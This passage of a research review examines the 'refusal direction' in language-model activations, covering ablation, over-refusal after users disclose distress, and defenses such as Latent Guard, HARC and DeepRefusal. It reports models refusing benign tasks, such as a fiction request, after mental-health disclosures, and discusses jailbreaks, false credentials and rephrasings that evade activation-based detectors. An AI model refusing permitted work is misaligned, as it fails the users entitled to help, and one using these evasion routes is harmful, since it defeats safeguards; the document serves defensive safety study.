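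In Phi, ablation removed almost all explicit refusals but not the vaguer ones. On the self-harm dataset, the share of replies that only referred the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy rose from 6.1% to 14.1%, so ablation probably turned some explicit refusals into replies of this kind.

Ablation increased the share of faulty replies in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama on the X posts, where refusals fell from 39.1% to zero and faults stayed at 21.7%. Faults may have increased because replies that engage with a post contain more claims that can be wrong. Another possible reason is that ablation makes the model respond less to signs of danger, which would explain why it named the risk less often. But refusals may often mention the risk, in which case removing them would also reduce how often it was named. Comparing only the posts that a model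 engaged with both before and after ablation would help separate these explanations.

### How much of the protocol's effect goes through the direction?

Guided prompts lowered the projection onto the refusal direction by about 2 to 4 standard deviations in Phi and 0.9 to 2.8 in Llama. Because these prompts were also much longer, and the team didn't test the protocol with harmless posts, some of the drop may be unrelated to refusal.

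A more informative test changes the projection directly. Let $g$ be the average fall under guidance. The team subtracted it from activations without guidance and added it back to activations with guidance:

$$x' = x - g\,\hat{r} \quad \text{(unguided)}, \qquad x' = x + g\,\hat{r} \quad \text{(guided)}.$$

If guidance reduces refusal by lowering the projection, the first edit should reduce refusals and the second should restore them. Both edits had the expected effect in Phi. The table gives the percentage of posts refused. Guidance for the Reddit posts included the labels as well as the protocol.

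| Posts | Unguided | Unguided, minus $g$ | Guided | Guided, plus $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 35.3 | 15.2 | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| Self-harm dataset | 37.4 | 16.3 | 18.5 | 47.0 |
| X | 39.9 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 52.9 |

On the Reddit posts, guidance lowered refusals by 33.6 points. Subtracting $g$ reproduced 20.1 of those points (60%), but adding it back reversed only 8.8 (26%). On the other two datasets, adding $g$ raised refusals above the unguided rate. Random shifts of the same size sometimes had large effects too, and one lowered guided refusals on the self-harm dataset from 18.5% to 6.5%. These results support a causal role for the direction in Phi, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its share of the effect.

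The choice of layer also calls for caution, because the team based it partly on how well the direction predicted refusals of the disclosures. When the team repeated the test on the Reddit posts at a layer chosen only from general instructions, most of the results held. But a random shift now lowered unguided refusals from 35.3% to 24.0%, not far from the 18.7% that subtracting $g$ produced.

Llama's results were different. Subtracting $g$ lowered refusals of the Reddit posts from 34.0% to 14.9%, but adding it under guidance left them at 0.5%. A larger push along the direction made guided Llama refuse some posts again, so the direction still had an influence, but guidance must also have reduced refusals in some other way. The paper says that random shifts reduced Llama's refusals about as much as subtracting $g$ did. That is true of explicit refusals on Reddit (7.7% after the random shift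 and 6.2% after subtracting $g$), but not of refusals overall (31.7% and 14.9%).

Even in Phi, restoring refusals didn't undo the improvement. With $g$ added back, 3.7% of guided replies to the Reddit posts had a fault, compared with 44.7% of unguided ones. The protocol therefore improves replies mainly through something other than the refusal direction, which is unsurprising because it tells the model what to include.

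### When the user describes their own state

Two other studies do vary what users say about themselves, and both find that an honest disclosure can increase refusal. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested models on multi-step tasks that required tools. Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) refused 27.8% of benign tasks when given no personal information, 38.1% when the task followed a short, ordinary biography of the user, and 46.0% when that biography also disclosed a mental health condition in one added sentence. The ordinary biography therefore accounted for more of the increase than the disclosure did. Across models, the disclosure's effects were modest and often not statistically reliable. Yildirim didn't measure activations.

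*EmoRSS* (2025) placed either a calm statement or a matching statement of distress before the same request. Distress raised the refusal rate for benign requests from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B. In one case, Llama declined to explain how to construct a fictional story involving deception and suggested that the user talk to a mental health professional.

Distress also moved benign requests toward refusal, raising their projections onto the refusal direction, but it did not consistently shift harmful requests. The gap between the two therefore narrowed. A jailbreak can also narrow this gap, but by moving harmful requests away from refusal, so readers of a study that reported only the gap could mistake the effect of distress for that of a jailbreak.

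Moving the activations back along the refusal direction did little to undo the effect: refusals of benign requests stayed at 21.4% in Llama and fell from 22.9% to 18.8% in Qwen. The team concludes that a single direction can't capture the change. But the edit was matched to a set of features that accounted for only 30% of the average shift along the direction in Llama and 59% in Qwen, so it appears to have reversed only part of that shift. In an earlier check on Qwen, steering along this direction also changed complete replies to benign requests no more than steering along a random one. The test therefore doesn't establish whether distress causes refusals by raising the projection onto the refusal direction.

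A much stronger push away from refusal, using 32 features related to the direction, worked better. The number of benign requests that received a real answer rose from 98 to 112 out of 128 in Llama and from 110 to 119 in Qwen. However, of the replies that had both answered the request and acknowledged the user's feelings, 9 of 30 in Llama and 18 of 61 in Qwen now only answered the request. That loss may not matter for a factual question, but it could be serious when someone discloses suicidal thoughts.

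### Mistaken refusals depend on the task

Another reason to doubt that one direction covers every refusal comes from Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They studied benign tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating a sentence that mentions a poison, and compared mistaken refusals of these tasks with correct refusals of harmful requests. They took two differences in means:

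$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \mu_{\text{benign, answered}}, \qquad v = \mu_{\text{benign, refused}} - \mu_{\text{benign, answered}}.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by task. Benign requests that the model refused were close to answered requests for the same task, and the direction of the small shift between them varied by task. For refused harmful requests, the directions were much more similar across tasks. The next table shows how much of each set of directions the best single direction captured.

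| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B (2025) | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The contrast is large only in Llama. In Gemma, the overall directions for the two kinds of refusal were very similar, with a cosine of 0.90, compared with 0.67 in Llama. The main Llama analysis covers only 48 mistaken refusals, all from translation or sentiment analysis.

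Maskey and colleagues argue that ablating the general refusal direction is the wrong way to fix mistaken refusals. In Llama, ablation lowered mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%, so the direction does contribute to them, but refusals of harmful requests fell even more, from 65% to 20%. A method that steers separately for each task was more selective. It eliminated the mistaken refusals, but still lowered refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 30%.

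Suppose a court interpreter asks a model to translate a threatening message and explains that it is evidence in a trial. If Llama's geometry holds for requests like this, the explanation might only need to move the request a short way toward the translations the model answers. The request's projection onto the general refusal direction might barely change, so a small shift wouldn't show that the explanation had failed. A large drop wouldn't be reassuring either if the same explanation also lowered the projection of an unrelated harmful request.

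A statement in the prompt could be more selective than steering because the model can relate it to the request. For example, the interpreter's explanation gives a reason to translate a threat but not to write a new one. To test whether a model makes that distinction, a researcher could put the explanation before each request and measure activations along both the general refusal direction and the direction for mistaken refusals of translation. None of these studies includes such measurements for a statement that explains the request.

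## Can the projection expose a false claim or help a model resist one?

No projection can tell a real nurse from an impostor who types the same words. A model computes its activations from the tokens in the prompt, so identical prompts give identical activations, apart from rounding differences that have nothing to do with the sender. If $t$ is the whole prompt and $h(t)$ its activations, then

$$P(\text{honest} \mid t, h(t)) = P(\text{honest} \mid t).$$

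If 1,000 people send the same message and 10 of them are lying, a detector that uses activations has to flag all 1,000 or none. When messages differ, the detector could pick up clues from the wording, since someone who misuses basic clinical terms is less likely to be a nurse, but an impostor can copy a real nurse's message word for word.

Telling a true claim from a false one takes information from outside the user's message. For example, a hospital that checks staff logins could include the result in the system message. The activations would then differ because the prompts would differ.

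The activations can show whether the model still represents a request as harmful after a claim has weakened its refusal. If it does, a deployer could block the request, send it to a human reviewer or ask for proof of the claim. But a harm signal wouldn't mean that the user had lied, since a real nurse who asks bluntly about lethal doses might trigger it too.

### Latent Guard: a detector built on the harm signal

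Latent Guard, the detector Zhao and colleagues built, flags any request with a positive harm signal. It uses only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts as reference samples. It needs no second model and classifies each request before the reply begins.

The baseline was Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with Latent Guard's and includes the jailbreak results given earlier. Llama Guard's scores also vary by model because each model has its own set of successful jailbreaks.

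| Model | Detector | Persuasion | Template | Harmless but refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | Llama Guard 3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 |
| | Latent Guard | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | Llama Guard 3 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | Latent Guard | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2 7B (2024) | Llama Guard 3 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 |
| | Latent Guard | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 |

Latent Guard did much better than Llama Guard on persuasion prompts, though it still missed many of them. The last column suggests that it could also reverse some mistaken refusals, but that test favoured Latent Guard. The refused prompts and some of its harmless reference examples both came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words in them.

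Latent Guard did worse on ToxicChat, a less familiar dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots. It wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe prompts when it used Llama 3's activations, 19.9% with Qwen2's and 64.7% with Llama 2's, compared with 7.4% for Llama Guard. With Llama 3's activations, it caught only 31.7% of the unsafe prompts, while Llama Guard caught 47.2%. In a batch of 1,000 prompts, 10 of them unsafe, the Llama 3 version would catch about 3 of the unsafe prompts and raise about 163 false alarms.

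Adding about 50 examples of sexual content to the harmful sample raised the Qwen2 version's detection rate for such content from 21.5% to 94.1%. The team reported this test only for unsafe text, so we can't tell whether false alarms also rose.

A more general reason to doubt detectors of this kind is that they may fail on datasets they weren't trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The classifiers were nearly perfect on new prompts from their training datasets but often failed on other datasets. One that used Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% on the familiar datasets but recognised only 41.7% of AdvBench's harmful requests.

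The team then kept the phrasing of harmful requests but replaced the harmful content, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The Llama classifier labelled only 20.6% of these altered AdvBench requests as harmless. When the team reworded the same harmless requests, the classifier labelled 96.0% correctly. The classifiers had evidently learned the phrasing of harmful requests more than their meaning. They also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts.

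These were trained classifiers that read the final layer. Latent Guard works differently, so it may not share the weakness to the same degree. If it does, a professional backstory could lower the harm signal just by changing how the request is phrased. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) also reports that an attack adapted to an activation-based detector defeated it.

### HARC: training the two signals to move together

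Latent Guard leaves the model unchanged. Chua and colleagues designed HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling) to change the model so that it refuses when a prompt activates either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction. They were motivated by the finding that some jailbreaks lower only one of these signals.

Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine similarity with the refusal direction at the assistant start. For each harmful training request, the penalty is

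$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $m = 0.5$. A request with $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$ has a penalty of $0 + 0.4$, so training raises its refusal signal. On harmless requests, any positive value of either signal counts as a penalty. Similar penalties cover the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the harm registers only once the model has started to write. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests in words and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

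This penalty pushes both signals up on harmful examples and down on harmless ones, but it doesn't tie one directly to the other. Whether they also move together on an unfamiliar backstory would need to be tested.

The team compared HARC with the unchanged model and five other methods. Refusal training and DPO train on example replies, Circuit Breakers and RepBend reshape activations, and CAST adds a refusal vector while the model runs. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B (2024). The attack columns show a judge's average harmfulness rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, not the share of attacks that succeeded. DeepInception hides the request inside layers of fiction.

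| Method | Persuasion | PAIR | DeepInception | XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 0.470 | 0.245 | 10.9% |
| Refusal training | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.090 | 23.9% |
| DPO | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 48.8% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.052 | 11.3% |
| RepBend | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 87.8% |
| CAST | 0.488 | 0.373 | 0.215 | 28.3% |
| HARC | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 3.5% |

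HARC nearly eliminated harmful answers to persuasion, and the model refused fewer harmless questions. RepBend blocked slightly more harmful answers, but it made the model refuse almost everything. In Qwen2.5-7B (2024), HARC lowered the persuasion score from 0.728 to 0.040 and also reduced refusals of XSTest questions.

HARC increased mistaken refusals more in larger models. It lowered the persuasion score of Qwen2.5-72B from 0.647 to 0.095, but raised the model's refusal rate on CoCoNot, another test of mistaken refusals, from 2.7% to 14.8%. In Llama-3.1-70B, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 7.4%. The paper describes both models as staying close to their baselines, which understates the change in the Qwen model.

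In the smaller Llama, the two ordinary training terms alone lowered the persuasion score from 0.655 to 0.130, and adding the penalties on the two signals lowered it to 0.010. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary terms lowered the score only to 0.360, so the penalties accounted for a far larger share of the reduction than in the smaller Llama.

HARC moved the projections of DAN persona prompts into the region of ordinary harmful requests, but the team didn't report how often the trained models still answered them. HARC also depends on an existing harm signal. CodeAttack, which barely activates either direction, still scored 0.290 in Llama after training, down from 0.350. A false credential that weakened the harm signal might get past HARC in the same way. The team didn't test attacks designed to evade HARC.

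### DeepRefusal: training with the refusal direction removed

In September 2025, Xie and colleagues described DeepRefusal, a method that trains the model to refuse even when the refusal direction is missing, rather than trying to protect that direction from context.

During training, a random draw selects about half of the layers, and within those layers a second draw selects about half of the tokens. For an activation $h$ at layer $l$ and token $t$, the edit is

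$$h' = h - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\, (\hat{r} \cdot h)\, \hat{r},$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 or 0. The method ablates the refusal direction only where both are 1, which is about a quarter of the time. The model still has to produce a refusal, so it learns to build one from whatever remains. Some training examples also begin with the opening of a harmful reply, from which the model has to recover.

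The test closest to a context-based jailbreak used hand-written templates. The next table compares DeepRefusal with Circuit Breakers on models from 2023 and 2024. The last two columns show the percentage of 200 harmless prompts that each trained model refused.

| Model | Templates succeed: unchanged | Circuit Breakers | DeepRefusal | Harmless refused: Circuit Breakers | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
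| Llama 3 8B | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 29.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 10.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 30.5 |

Only Mistral was a demanding test, because the templates rarely worked on the other three models even without a defense. On Mistral, DeepRefusal cut the templates' success rate from 82.8% to 1.5%, about as well as Circuit Breakers did. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced it to 17.7%.

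The paper says that the method doesn't significantly increase mistaken refusals, but it gives no figures for the unchanged models, so the table can't confirm this. In a separate test on Llama 3, mistaken refusals rose from 20.0% when training never removed the refusal direction to 28.5% at the chosen removal rate and 49.5% when training always removed it. A much lower rate stopped every template attack, with mistaken refusals at 22.0%. Most of the increase at the chosen rate therefore came from the additional removal used to protect against other attacks, such as adversarial suffixes and direct edits to the activations.

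After this training, a low projection onto the original direction no longer implies that the model will answer. In Llama 2, ablating the original direction never produced a harmful answer, but ablating a direction recomputed from the trained model did so 36.9% of the time, so some of the refusal had moved to a new direction. Measuring a credential's effect on such a model would require extracting the direction again.

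Chua and colleagues didn't include DeepRefusal among their baselines, and the two papers score attacks differently, so there is no direct evidence about which method better helps a model resist a false claim.

### Should a stated profession change the answer?

Xie and colleagues want the model to reply safely to every harmful instruction, whatever the surrounding context. On this view, a user's claim should not change whether the model refuses. The best argument for this is that the model has little ability to verify such claims. If "I am a nurse" unlocks an answer, anyone can get that answer by typing the sentence, and attackers will soon learn which claims work. Ignoring users' descriptions of themselves would also help honest people whom context now harms, such as the users in Yildirim's study whose ordinary biographies made Claude Opus 4.5 refuse more benign tasks.

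The opposing view is that whether a request is proper can depend partly on who is asking. A nurse may need to know the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous, and a model that ignores her profession may fail her and her patient. Maskey and colleagues' study of mistaken refusals supports part of this view, because it treats translating a sentence about poison as a legitimate task despite the alarming content. However, their examples vary the task, not the person asking.

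A claim doesn't have to be verifiable to be evidence. Let $q$ be the share of honest people among those who send a particular prompt, $B$ the benefit of answering an honest sender and $C$ the harm of answering a dishonest one. Answering does more good than harm when

$$qB > (1 - q)\,C.$$

Suppose $B = 1$ and $C = 20$. If 90% of senders are honest, the expected benefit of answering is 0.9 and the expected harm is 2, so the model should refuse. If 99% of those who also say they are nurses are honest, the expected benefit of answering them is 0.99 and the expected harm is 0.2, so the model should answer. If $C = 1{,}000$, the expected harm of answering this group rises to 10, so the model should refuse them too.

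The disagreement is largely about how bad the worst use of an answer would be and how quickly impostors adopt a claim that works. Almost no level of honesty among the senders would justify giving instructions that could help someone kill many people, but a few impostors matter little if the answer is a maximum dose printed on a package leaflet.

HARC and DeepRefusal leave this choice to whoever labels the training data. If the labelers mark a nurse's question about lethal doses as harmful, both methods train the model to refuse her. Their published tests of mistaken refusals might not reveal this problem, because they use questions that are harmless whoever asks, such as how to kill a Python process.
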